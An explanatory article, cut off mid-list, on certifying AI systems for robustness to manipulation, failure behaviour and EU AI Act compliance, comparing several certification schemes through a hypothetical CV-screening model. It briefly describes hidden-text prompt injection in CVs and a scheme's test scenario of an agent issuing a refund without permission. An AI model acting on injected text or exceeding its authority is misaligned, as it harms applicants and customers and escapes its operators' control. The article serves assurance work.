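# Certifying AI models: robustness to manipulation, failure behaviour and regulatory compliance

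## What a certificate for an AI model claims, and why the claim has three parts

To certify an AI model, an assessor checks it against a stated set of requirements and then issues a certificate stating that the model meets them. Makers of lifts and aircraft have worked with such certificates for decades. Certification came later to AI models and suits them less well, because a training algorithm derives a model's behaviour from data, rather than a programmer writing it out, and the assessor has to judge the result.

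A full check has three parts. Robustness to manipulation is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as required when someone deliberately alters its inputs, training data or surroundings. Failure behaviour is what the model and the system around it do when the model is wrong, uncertain or outside its domain. Regulatory compliance is conformity with the laws and standards that apply to the system. Developers neglect all three. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes audits by the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria. The audits' typical findings include risk assessments that leave out malicious users, misjudge the impact of wrong predictions, or omit the system's classification under the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

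### A model that screens job applications

A hypothetical recruitment company receives 10,000 job applications a day on behalf of many employers. Its model scores each application using the CV, the application form and the job description. Software around the model passes applications that score above a cut-off to a human recruiter and sends the other applicants a rejection without anyone reading their applications.

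Applicants have the most obvious motive to manipulate the model. One might paste the job advertisement into a CV in white text on a white page, so that the software reads it but a recruiter doesn't see it. Another might pay a service that has found by trial and error which phrases raise the score. Someone who supplies training data could plant examples that teach the model to favour graduates of a particular school.

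Rejecting a suitable applicant does more harm than passing an unsuitable one. An unsuitable applicant takes up a few minutes of a recruiter's time, but a suitable one who is rejected loses a chance at a job, and the company never finds out. If the model made this mistake in 1 per cent of all applications, there would be 100 wrongful rejections a day, or 36,500 a year. Several employers may also use the same model to screen the same person.

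Annex III of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which are lawful only if extra duties are met. The list includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". One reason for the rules, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone.

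The company would probably remain in this category even if a human made the final decision. The European Commission discusses a similar system at an employment agency, where caseworkers use a ranking of candidates and may rely on it heavily. It counts the system as high-risk because the ranking directly affects which candidates the agency refers to employers. The duties for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

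### Who makes the statement

Much of the vocabulary of certification is older than AI. ISO/IEC (2020), the two main international standards organisations, defined it in standard 17000. Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though it can also find that they are not. In many fields the law sets the procedure. An audit is one part of conformity assessment, in which the auditor gathers information about the object and judges objectively how far it meets the requirements. Those requirements must be set before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to gather. The statement of conformity comes only after a review of the findings and a decision.

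The name of that statement depends on who issues it. A maker who vouches for its own product issues a declaration, which is a first-party statement. It is still a first-party statement if the maker hires a consultant who acts for it and under its control. A second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer, and ISO/IEC have no special word for a customer's statement. They reserve "certification" for statements by a third party, who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. So the recruitment company can declare that its screening model is sound, and an employer who buys the service can send in its own auditors, but neither can certify the model in this sense.

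*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that AI systems must be assessed independently, with a clear separation between those who build them and those who evaluate them. An independent assessor may still lack competence, so accreditation exists to check it. Under the EU regulation that European Accreditation quotes, a national accreditation body attests that an assessor meets the standards for "a specific conformity assessment activity". Accreditation to audit management procedures therefore does not by itself show that a firm can test a model by attacking it.

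Sources differ somewhat on how much a certificate guarantees. In *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe treat an audit as a checklist and certification as a guarantee of results. They have aviation in mind, where software should perform its function safely under all foreseeable conditions. ISO/IEC take the more modest view that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. The modest view is the realistic one for learned models because, as Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe point out, what people call certification of a model is usually a set of estimates of chosen metrics.

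### Model, system or organisation

A certificate also has to specify what it covers. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In the screening case, the model is the function that turns an application into a score. The system includes the software that extracts text from PDFs, the cut-off, the rejection e-mail and the recruiter's screen.

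Both weaknesses and remedies can lie either in the model or in the system around it. The company could defeat the white-text trick by discarding invisible text before it reaches the model. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior*, give a similar example from privacy. Some attacks use a model's output probabilities to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. If the service never shows those probabilities, the attack fails, even though the model itself has no protection. Conversely, a system that applies a badly chosen cut-off to a sound model's output will turn away good applicants. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* therefore calls for assessors to evaluate deployed systems as well as models. The distinction also matters legally, because frameworks such as the AI Act seek to place different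 duties on model providers and system providers, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes.

The last thing a certificate can cover is the organisation. ISO/IEC (2025) set requirements for the bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures for developing, providing or using AI, against ISO/IEC 42001. Such standards deal mainly with organisational practice, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains, while the AI Act targets individual systems. A management certificate can therefore be good evidence that the recruitment company reviews its risks without giving an error rate for the screening model. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) argues that a certificate should cover the quality of the finished product as well as the process behind it. The paper comes from the group behind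 TÜV Austria's certificate, and that group has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the distinction between product and process is still valid.

### The form of the claim

*Machine Learning Certification*, from the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, RBC Borealis, describes a certificate as a claim that a model has property (a), up to threshold (b), over input range (c). The property is the absence of some failure. The claim is limited to a threshold and an input range because checking a model at every threshold and on every possible input would take far too much computation. One model will usually need several such claims.

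A toy example from RBC Borealis shows that whether a model passes depends on the limits set in the claim. The model is y = x², and the claim is that any input within 0.3 of 1 gives an output within 0.3 of 1. The claim is false, since an input of 1.2 gives 1.44. Shrinking both limits together does not help, because the curve roughly doubles small changes near that point. But the same model passes if the output limit is raised to 0.7 and the input limit stays at 0.3, because the worst case, an input of 1.3, gives 1.69.

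Anisetti and colleagues use a slightly different triple: a property, a target and a method for collecting evidence. In ordinary software, the property can be defined without the test, as when "confidentiality" is paired with the name of an encryption algorithm. They argue that the property of a learned model has to include the test, because "robust" means little until someone specifies how the testers craft their attacks.

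The target matters just as much, because simply calling a model "robust" can hide the fact that one target passed and another failed. In the worked example, a malware detector is checked for robustness separately in its training data, its training process and the finished model. The data passed because a search for planted samples found none, but the process failed because the developers had left out adversarial training, in which a model learns from manipulated examples with correct labels.

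For the screening model, one claim per component might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Component | (a) Property | (b) Threshold | (c) Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to manipulation | Hidden text, inserted by a fixed recipe, does not turn a rejection into a pass | At most 1 in 100 rejected applications flips | English-language PDF applications for office jobs |
| Failure behaviour | Where the model would wrongly reject someone, the system withholds the decision and a recruiter takes over | At least 90 in 100 such cases | The same applications, plus scans and other languages |
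| Regulatory compliance | The system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Every requirement that applies | Recruitment within the EU |

The range for failure behaviour is deliberately wider than the range for robustness, because the system will receive applications that the model was never built for and has to handle them sensibly.

Compliance fits the three-part form least well. Some legal requirements can be expressed as numbers, but Schweighofer and colleagues class others as qualitative, such as whether a person can intervene in the system in time. An assessor can only argue that such a requirement is met, so the middle part of the claim becomes a yes or a no. Even when there is a number, people may misunderstand it. One flipped decision in 100 sounds strict, but if 2,000 rejected applicants a day tried the manipulation, 20 would get through. RBC Borealis concedes that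 there are few systematic ways to choose these specifications, and that explaining a threshold to the people who rely on it is still an open problem.

### Why software certification does not carry over

Aviation has the most demanding tradition of software certification, and its central standard, DO-178C, rests on traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that every line of code must trace back to a requirement and every requirement forward to code, so that all code has a purpose and no requirement is missed. If a programmer had written the screening software by hand, with a rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence when the job needs one, an assessor could find that rule in the code.

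A trained model's behaviour comes from many numerical weights that the learning algorithm adjusted automatically, so there is no specific part to trace to a requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that no ML model can achieve DO-178C's traceability objectives. It also finds a way to avoid the problem for software at Level D, a low level of criticality, where DO-178C sets no objectives for the most detailed layer of requirements. The paper places the model in that layer. The obstacle may therefore disappear for minor functions, but it remains serious for critical ones.

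*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) traces the trouble to a link between requirements and implementation that is "statistical rather than deterministic", a phrase it takes from a European aviation report. It also argues that neural networks break the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. That seems too strong for a model like the CV-screening one. After training, engineers can freeze the weights and run the model so that the same CV always gets the same score. The harder problem is that nobody can work out from the requirements what score a new CV will get, so assessors have to measure the model's scores on a sample of CVs.

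The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean have proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Assessors check that the data have a known origin and cover the intended conditions, that training is repeatable and converges, and that the finished model performs. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe object that this procedure settles each stage in turn and so ignores the possibility that the data change later. This is a real concern for the screening model, because applicants rewrite their CVs as fashions and job titles change. Aviation's standard for machine learning, ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE, the European body writing it, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026 on its *WG 114* page.

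### Three separate questions

A good result for robustness cannot stand in for the other parts of the claim, as Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe show. In the research literature, a model f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within some distance Δ of x. This definition compares the model's answers only with each other, not with the right answer. A robust model can therefore give the same wrong answer about an applicant after every small change to the CV. A screening model that rejected all 10,000 applications every day would be robust at any distance.

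Certified accuracy is a partial remedy. It counts a test input only if the model gets it right and provably keeps its answer under small changes, so it measures correctness, but only on inputs whose right answer is already known. It does not address a further objection from Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe, who ask what happens under larger changes. Much research considers changes too slight for a human to notice, but in an automatic system no human is looking, and an applicant who wants to fool the screening model can rewrite the whole CV. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe add that practitioners often use "robust" to mean that a model performs as well in use as it did in testing, so a certificate has to state which meaning it uses.

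Accuracy does not measure failure behaviour either. Two screening models might each wrongly reject 100 people a day. One makes its mistakes on borderline files and gives them middling scores, so the software can hold those files back for a recruiter. The other rejects, with high confidence, nearly everyone who has taken several years out to care for a relative, and no recruiter sees the files. A test that only counted errors would rank the two models equal. The harm also depends on whom the mistakes affect, whether anyone can notice them and what takes over when they happen.

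A model can also pass both technical checks and break the law. If the company trained it on the decisions of recruiters who favoured men, it can match those decisions closely, resist manipulation, hand over its doubtful cases and still discriminate against women. Other models are illegal because of their purpose, however accurate they are. For example, the European Commission lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the AI Act's prohibited practices.

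The legal check does not make the technical ones redundant either, although it overlaps with them, since Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe, who reviewed AI legislation in several countries while the Act was still a draft, found that the legislation described the finished product but did not define the metrics for measuring it. Someone else therefore has to set the limits, such as how many flipped rejections are acceptable.

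## Choosing a scheme: how existing frameworks divide the work

A company settles many of those limits when it chooses a certification scheme, which sets out what assessors check, how they check it and who may issue the certificate. Existing schemes cover manipulation, failure and legal compliance under different headings, and some omit one of the three. The recruitment company therefore has to find out whether and where a scheme's requirements cover each of them before it can judge what a certificate would be worth.

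### TÜV AUSTRIA's three pillars

TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. These overlap with the three components but don't match them one to one.

Schweighofer and colleagues divide the functional requirements, the core of the catalogue, into 13 sections that roughly follow the life of a system. Sections 1 to 3 cover the use case, the risk assessment and the application domain, and sections 4 to 7 run from data collection to model development. In section 8 auditors check the model's measured performance with a statistical test, and in section 9 they look at individual decisions. Sections 10 to 13 cover explainability, operation, failure handling, and transparency and communication.

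Section 12, on failure handling, requires a fallback for unexpected inputs. Auditors often find that developers never tested the input filters separately from the model, or kept no log of when the fallback took over. Without that log, the recruitment company wouldn't know how many scanned CVs had gone to a recruiter because the software couldn't read them. But section 12 covers only part of failure behaviour, because the model can also confidently reject a good applicant whose CV looks ordinary. To catch such errors, an assessor has to use the risk assessment in section 2, which should consider the impact of wrong predictions, and the inspection of individual decisions in section 9.

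The catalogue splits manipulation between two pillars. Under secure software development, the company analyses threats and plans its defences. The threats include AI-specific ones, such as evasion attacks, which alter an input to change the model's answer, and inversion attacks, which extract information from the model. Under the functional requirements, the risk assessment has to allow for malicious users, and the performance thresholds can include resistance to attack. The auditors also require that possible attack routes and defences be assessed and that the model be tested against up-to-date attack algorithms.

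Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning, privacy attacks and misuse to future work. If a supplier planted training examples that favour graduates of one school, the threat analysis might mention the danger, but the catalogue would not yet prescribe a way to look for the examples. The security pillar is also only a baseline, so the maker of an AI system with relevant security risks needs a separate certificate under an established standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

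Legal compliance is also spread across more than one part of the framework. The company has to classify its system under the AI Act as part of the functional requirements, while the ethics and data privacy pillar covers accessibility, discrimination and the core of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That pillar also covers whether anyone should build the system at all, a question the law may not settle.

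### CertAInty's objectives and means of compliance

The Swiss CertAInty scheme, which researchers developed with the certification company CertX, has more headings and much more detail. Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe in *AI Assessment in Practice* how the team analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and turned them into objectives. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which may be a process, a document or a technical method. For example, one objective is to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. To meet it, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, states the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice.

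| Heading | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The scheme covers resistance to adversarial attacks mainly under reliability, so its cybersecurity objectives, only 5 of the 139, understate its attention to manipulation. Under reliability, it sorts inputs into regular cases with minor disturbances, robustness cases with larger ones, and cases outside the system's domain. For the screening model, a clean CV would be a regular case, a CV in a language missing from its training data would be outside its domain, and both a crooked scan and a CV with hidden text would be robustness cases. Crooked scans and hidden text need different tests, because a scanner produces faults at random while an applicant can keep trying until something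 works. A good average score on crooked scans is therefore weak evidence that the model resists hidden text.

The scheme covers failure behaviour partly under reliability, which includes catching errors and estimating uncertainty, and partly under human oversight, which it divides into four levels. These range from a human making every decision with the AI as an aid to the AI working alone once people have set it up. The screening system fits both extremes, because a recruiter decides about every application that passes but no human looks at the rejections, where the worst errors happen. An assessor who gave the whole system a single level would miss this difference.

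The scheme's main technical contribution is a list of 95 methods for assessing models. Regulations and standards rarely specify which method to use, so the team collected candidates from research and selected 50 for empirical testing. They tried the workflow on two systems that both analyse images, so its suitability for CVs is less certain.

A more serious limitation for a hiring system is that Forster and colleagues had not yet added fairness or data privacy to CertAInty, so a company could meet all 139 objectives with a model that discriminates against women. They point out that fairness has no universally accepted metrics.

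### Fraunhofer's six dimensions

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the AI Assessment Catalog of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, sets out six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The catalogue is a publicly available guide of about 160 pages for developers and assessors. Its original German version dates from 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft.

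An assessment has four steps. The assessor analyses the risks in each dimension, then sets objectives for reducing them, measurable where possible. The developer lists the measures taken over the system's life to reach those objectives. Finally, someone must argue that the measures achieved the objectives, taking account of conflicts between dimensions. The catalogue starts from risk because the right criteria depend on the use. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues note that software that analyses job applications must meet different requirements from software that inspects car bodies.

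Each dimension is divided into "risk areas", which show where the three components fit. The five under reliability are performance in standard cases, robustness, interception of errors, uncertainty estimation and control of changes over time. Safety and security adds functional safety, integrity and availability, and its own control of changes. Failure behaviour is easy to find because catching errors, expressing doubt and preventing harm each have a separate risk area. Manipulation is harder to place, since hidden text in a CV would seem to belong under robustness and tampering with the stored model under integrity. If an attack combined the two, two teams of assessors could each believe that the other had covered it.

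The catalogue has no dimension for legal compliance. Its fairness, transparency and data protection dimensions cover much of what the law requires, but an assessor who finished all six dimensions would still have to check the system against the AI Act article by article.

### A framework that starts from the law

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from the Act's duties for high-risk systems and grouping them under eleven requirements. Seven of these, including human oversight and privacy, follow the principles for trustworthy AI set out by an earlier EU expert group. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. This framework therefore treats robustness to manipulation and failure behaviour as parts of compliance.

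Both fall mainly under the requirement called "technical robustness and safety", which corresponds to Article 15 of the Act. It has four subdivisions, with seven methods of verification between them:

| Subdivision | Methods |
|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress tests, detection of changes in the data, deliberate fault injection, backup components |
| Robustness to attacks | Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker |
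| Fallback and fail-safe | Transfer of control to a human |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Check that the model's confidence matches its performance |

The framework labels each method as either a control, meaning a check on processes and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. It also labels whether the method examines the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. These labels show what kind of evidence a certificate would rest on. The human fallback, for instance, counts as a control, so the assessor confirms that a mechanism for handing over to a human exists. The recruitment company could pass this check with a review queue that never receives a case because the model is always confident.

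Some of the tests require less than their names suggest. For red teaming, the assessor checks whether anyone has done adversarial testing, but the framework sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. Buscemi and colleagues do not intend their mapping to be prescriptive or exhaustive, and it works best as an index of the evidence the law requires. An assessor would have to add thresholds before using it to pass or fail a system.

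### Schemes for security and for agents

Some schemes deliberately cover less. HITRUST, an American organisation best known for certifying information security in health care, offers an AI security certification for deployed systems to supplement its general security certificates. The AI certification mainly covers safeguards against threats such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. White text in a CV can be prompt injection if the screening model is a language model. The company could hold a security certificate even if its model wrongly rejected 100 honest applicants a day.

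AIUC-1 is broader and applies to AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often using other software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 version, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some requirements are optional, and others apply only to certain kinds of agent.

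AIUC-1's strictest requirements concern manipulation. A third party must attack the system at least every quarter, using prompt injection and other methods, and the company must assign someone to fix what the testers find. The company must also monitor for attacks during normal use.

For failure behaviour, the scheme combines safeguards, tests and plans. In AIUC's hypothetical example, an agent tries to issue a refund without permission. The company restricts the agent to approved tools and caps its transactions, and outside testers then try to make it exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary safeguard, and the requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review is optional. AIUC lists failure plans as mandatory in its description of the scheme's core evidence, but they cover what staff do after a serious incident, such as freezing the system and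 telling customers. Staff would not use these plans if the screening system wrongly rejected someone and nobody noticed.

The only requirement on legal compliance is that the company document which laws and standards apply and how it intends to comply with them, and review that record every six months. An auditor can confirm that the record exists without concluding that the system is lawful.

For AIUC-1 certification, outside auditors assess the controls of the company seeking the certificate, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard and sells insurance for AI agents. Selling insurance could make AIUC stricter, since it loses money when a certified agent causes damage, but it also earns more when more customers pass. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or testing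 methods can create false confidence. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate's weight will depend on the scheme's structure, governance and market acceptance.

That acceptance is growing. BSI, the British certification body, now audits operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI advertises three accreditations alongside this service, but they are for certifying management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, lets companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of security information. It also contributes to the standard, so its recognition is not wholly independent.

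### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Object | Robustness to manipulation | Failure behaviour | Regulatory compliance | Product or process | Public catalogue | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV AUSTRIA Trusted AI | AI system | Two pillars; poisoning tests still to come | Section 12, with parts elsewhere | Ethics and data privacy pillar; AI Act class under functional requirements | Both, with a statistical product test | Published overview | Voluntary; not accredited |
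| CertAInty | AI system | Mainly under reliability | Reliability, safety and human oversight | Draws on EU law; fairness and privacy still to come | Both | Published outline and examples | Voluntary |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | AI application | Reliability; safety and security | Several risk areas in the same two dimensions | No heading; partly covered by fairness, transparency and data protection | Both | Yes | Guidance |
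| AI Act mapping of 2025 | High-risk AI system; no certificate | One subdivision of technical robustness | Other subdivisions of the same requirement | The whole framework | Both, labelled as tests or controls | Yes | Research proposal |
| HITRUST AI security | Security of a deployed AI system | The main subject | Security incidents only | Outside the main subject | Mainly safeguards and processes | Yes, under HITRUST's terms | Voluntary |
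| AIUC-1 | Identified AI agent system | Attack tests every quarter | Tests, safeguards and failure plans | Documentation | Both | Yes | Voluntary |

None of these frameworks gives a company the legal presumption that it meets the AI Act. That presumption comes from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Schweighofer and colleagues state that their scheme is not accredited and does not replace assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to carry out such assessments. They expect the scheme to satisfy the coming standards, but a company that buys the certificate on that expectation takes the risk that it won't. The recruitment company has some time to wait for the standards, since its duties under the Act do not start until December 2027.

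### Three components or more

The case for three components is that each needs different skills and produces different evidence. The first involves attacking the system, the second measuring what happens when it errs, and the third comparing it with the law. A short list also makes omissions easier to notice. Readers are likely to question a blank under "failure behaviour" on a certificate, but they may not notice that nobody tested the review queue when they are reading a catalogue of six dimensions or eleven requirements.

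A short list can also hide important topics, most of all fairness. Fairness seems to belong under compliance, because discrimination in hiring is illegal and the law supplies the standard for judging it. But if an assessor treats compliance as paperwork, fairness is reduced to a paragraph in a policy document. AIUC-1 avoids this. Its compliance requirement covers only documentation, but it lists bias separately, among the harmful outputs that outside experts test every quarter. TÜV AUSTRIA also divides the subject, placing measurable bias under the functional requirements and the wider question of discrimination under ethics.

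The same division would work in a three-part scheme. Wrongful rejections are errors, so the assessor can count them separately for men and women when testing failure behaviour, then judge under compliance whether any difference is lawful. The two tasks have to be coordinated, because measuring bias may require sensitive personal data. Amendments to the AI Act now in force extend the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

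Transparency fits better under compliance, since much of it consists of duties to inform people. Forster and colleagues distinguish between the information owed to users, to the people affected and to experts. A rejected applicant's right to an explanation is a legal matter. But if a recruiter needs an on-screen explanation to spot a bad score, the assessor should test whether it helps, as part of failure behaviour.

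Ordinary accuracy does not fit neatly into a three-part scheme. It is neither resistance to attack nor behaviour after an error, and although Article 15 of the AI Act requires it, a legal check may not measure it. The auditors at TÜV AUSTRIA establish that a system is accurate enough under its expected conditions before assessing its robustness. The scheme needs the same preliminary step, or it could certify a model that withstands every attack but hands over nearly every case as too uncertain to decide.

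For the screening system, TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is the best starting point of the six, because it ties the certificate to a specific system and requires a statistical test of the product. The company would have to add a search for poisoned training data and a test for confident errors on ordinary CVs. It could take its fairness criteria from the Fraunhofer catalogue and use the AI Act mapping to organise its legal evidence. AIUC-1 would become relevant if the company replaced the scoring model with an agent that looked up applicants online and wrote to them.

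## Fixing the claim: domain, thresholds and sample sizes

A statistical test like TÜV AUSTRIA's can support a certificate only if the company and the auditors agree on the application domain and the minimum performance requirements before anyone runs the model. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* sets out three steps: define the domain, set the requirements, then test the model on independent random samples. The order matters because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always find one that its model meets.

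### The application domain and the sampling rule

Schweighofer and colleagues ask for a domain definition in three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing independent test cases, detailed enough for a third party to repeat the evaluation. For the screening model, the first part might be "applications for office jobs with employers in the EU" and the second "English-language PDFs with machine-readable text". The third might require the auditors to take all applications from the four weeks after the company froze the model, keep one per person, and draw the test cases at random.

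The sampling rule needs as much care as the rest, because the same model can score very differently under two rules. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a factory uses an AI system to find scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80 per cent are blue and 20 per cent red. The system judges 85 per cent of the blue parts correctly but only 5 per cent of the red ones. If the auditors draw parts at random from production, the expected score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 5 = 69 per cent. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, it is 45 per cent.

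Both scores are correct. The first estimates how often the system will be right about the next part off the line, but it hides the failure on red parts. The second shows that failure but gives a lot of weight to a colour the factory seldom produces. Drawing equal numbers of each colour can also overstate how well a system will perform in the factory. If it were right on 85 per cent of the rare red parts and 20 per cent of the blue ones, the score would rise from 33 per cent to about 52. A score on a certificate therefore means little unless the certificate also states the sampling rule.

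The test cases also have to be independent of the training. *Functional trustworthiness* requires that no information about them reach the training process, even through the engineers' own knowledge. It therefore rejects fixed test sets for certification. Once certification depends on a known set of cases, information about those cases will reach development.

Leaks can be hard to spot. Auditors at TÜV AUSTRIA have found images from one video split between the training and test data. The screening model has the same problem when someone applies for six jobs with nearly the same CV. If some of those applications are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can do well on the test by memorising that person's CV. Keeping one application per person in the test data stops the auditors from counting six near-copies as six pieces of evidence, but they still have to check the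 training data for that person's earlier applications.

Some vagueness remains because people can interpret the same domain definition differently. One auditor might count a warehouse supervisor's post as an office job and another might not. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law and read the definition as an "average informed user" would understand it.

### Minimum performance requirements

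The company first sets each threshold from its business case and legal duties, then refines it through a risk analysis. *Functional trustworthiness* points out that this changes the usual role of risk analysis. Engineers normally estimate how likely a fault is and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. While a model is still in development, the likelihood of each error is not yet fixed, so the company decides how often the error may happen. That limit becomes the minimum performance requirement.

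The company also has to choose the denominator for its error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily applicants are suitable, and the model rejects 8,000 people, including 100 of the suitable ones. The wrongful rejections amount to 1 per cent of all applications, 1.25 per cent of rejections, or 10 per cent of suitable applicants. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure than any of these, since a model that rejected everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time.

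Rejections are the easiest to sample, because the auditors can draw from the rejected applications and have recruiters read them. A limit of 1 per cent of rejections would allow up to 80 wrongful ones a day, or 29,200 a year. If the risk analysis shows that this is too many, the limit could be lowered to 0.1 per cent, which would allow up to 8 a day. Either limit needs a second requirement that covers suitable applicants. Without it, a model could reject every suitable applicant and still pass on a day when few of them applied.

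Someone must also decide which rejections were wrong. Two recruiters could read each sampled application without seeing the model's score, and a third could settle disagreements. The test then measures agreement with recruiters, so it will not detect any prejudice they share.

### From a score to a pass

A model may score above the threshold on a sample by chance. Auditors therefore assume that the model is not good enough (the null hypothesis). They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would score at least as well. The model passes if the p-value is below a significance level α, usually 0.05, that the auditors fixed beforehand.

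Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a required accuracy of 90 per cent. A model that gets 94 of 100 cases right does not pass, because a model with a true accuracy of only 90 per cent would do at least as well about 12 times in 100 (p = 0.117). A model that gets 188 of 200 right has the same 94 per cent score but passes (p = 0.032). With only 100 cases, a model would need 96 correct answers to pass.

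An adequate model may fail the test because the sample was too small, so failure doesn't prove that a model is inadequate. A significance level of 0.05 limits the chance that an inadequate model will pass to 5 per cent. The share of certificates that are wrong may be higher or lower than that, because it also depends on how many inadequate models companies submit.

For rare errors, there is a simple way to work out the smallest useful sample. Let δ be the highest acceptable failure rate. If the model fails at exactly that rate, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − δ)ⁿ. The auditors want this chance to be no greater than α, and taking logarithms gives:

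n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − δ)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05) that the failure rate is below δ = 1 per cent takes n = 299 cases without a single failure. For δ = 0.1 per cent, n is 2,995, or about three thousand.

Such a test often fails good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. The auditors can instead use a larger sample and allow one or two failures. One failure in 473 cases, or two in 628, supports the same claim as none in 299. The two-failure version raises the same model's chance of passing to 39 per cent. The auditors have to choose the version in advance, because extending the sample each time a failure turns up would give the model extra chances to pass.

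### Several requirements at once

Each additional test gives a model another chance to pass by luck. If a model sits exactly at the limit on ten requirements and the auditors test each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need a p-value of 0.005 or less. With only two requirements, the level for each would be 0.025, and the 188 out of 200 in the earlier example would no longer pass.

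Schweighofer and colleagues warn that the correction becomes too strict when there are many tests. Whether auditors need it depends on how people will use the certificate. If a model must pass all ten tests to be certified, one that falls short on any of them has at most a 5 per cent chance of being certified, even without a correction. The correction matters when readers will rely on each result separately, when a company submits ten versions of a model and keeps the one that passes, or when auditors repeatedly test a model after updates.

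### A two-stage scheme

So far the company has set its own limits, because the AI Act leaves them open. Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), propose that a public authority set them instead, in a scheme that separates the choice of a limit from the measurement.

In the first stage, the authority sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input changes ε within which the model must stay reliable. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. In the second stage, the developer uses two statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system is certified only if that bound is no higher than δ. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test with the same δ and ε to confirm or refute the certificate.

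Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's emergency braking system. The authority divides the total risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weights each by how often the car will meet it:

ω₁ × P(failure | ε₁) + ω₂ × P(failure | ε₂) + … ≤ δ

Here ω is the weight of a condition and ε is the range of changes it causes. This is a worked scenario, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a real deployed system to future work. They also report that no major jurisdiction has yet set such failure rates.

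The first stage would be useful whatever method followed it, because someone would have to state publicly how many errors are acceptable. The second stage depends on whether RoMA and gRoMA can produce the required estimates.

### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe a way to estimate how often small random changes to one input would make a model change its answer. It needs no access to the model's weights, only to its confidence scores. It has four steps:

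1. Create many random variants of the input, usually 1,000, none of which differs from the original by more than ε.
2. Run the model on each variant and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong answer.
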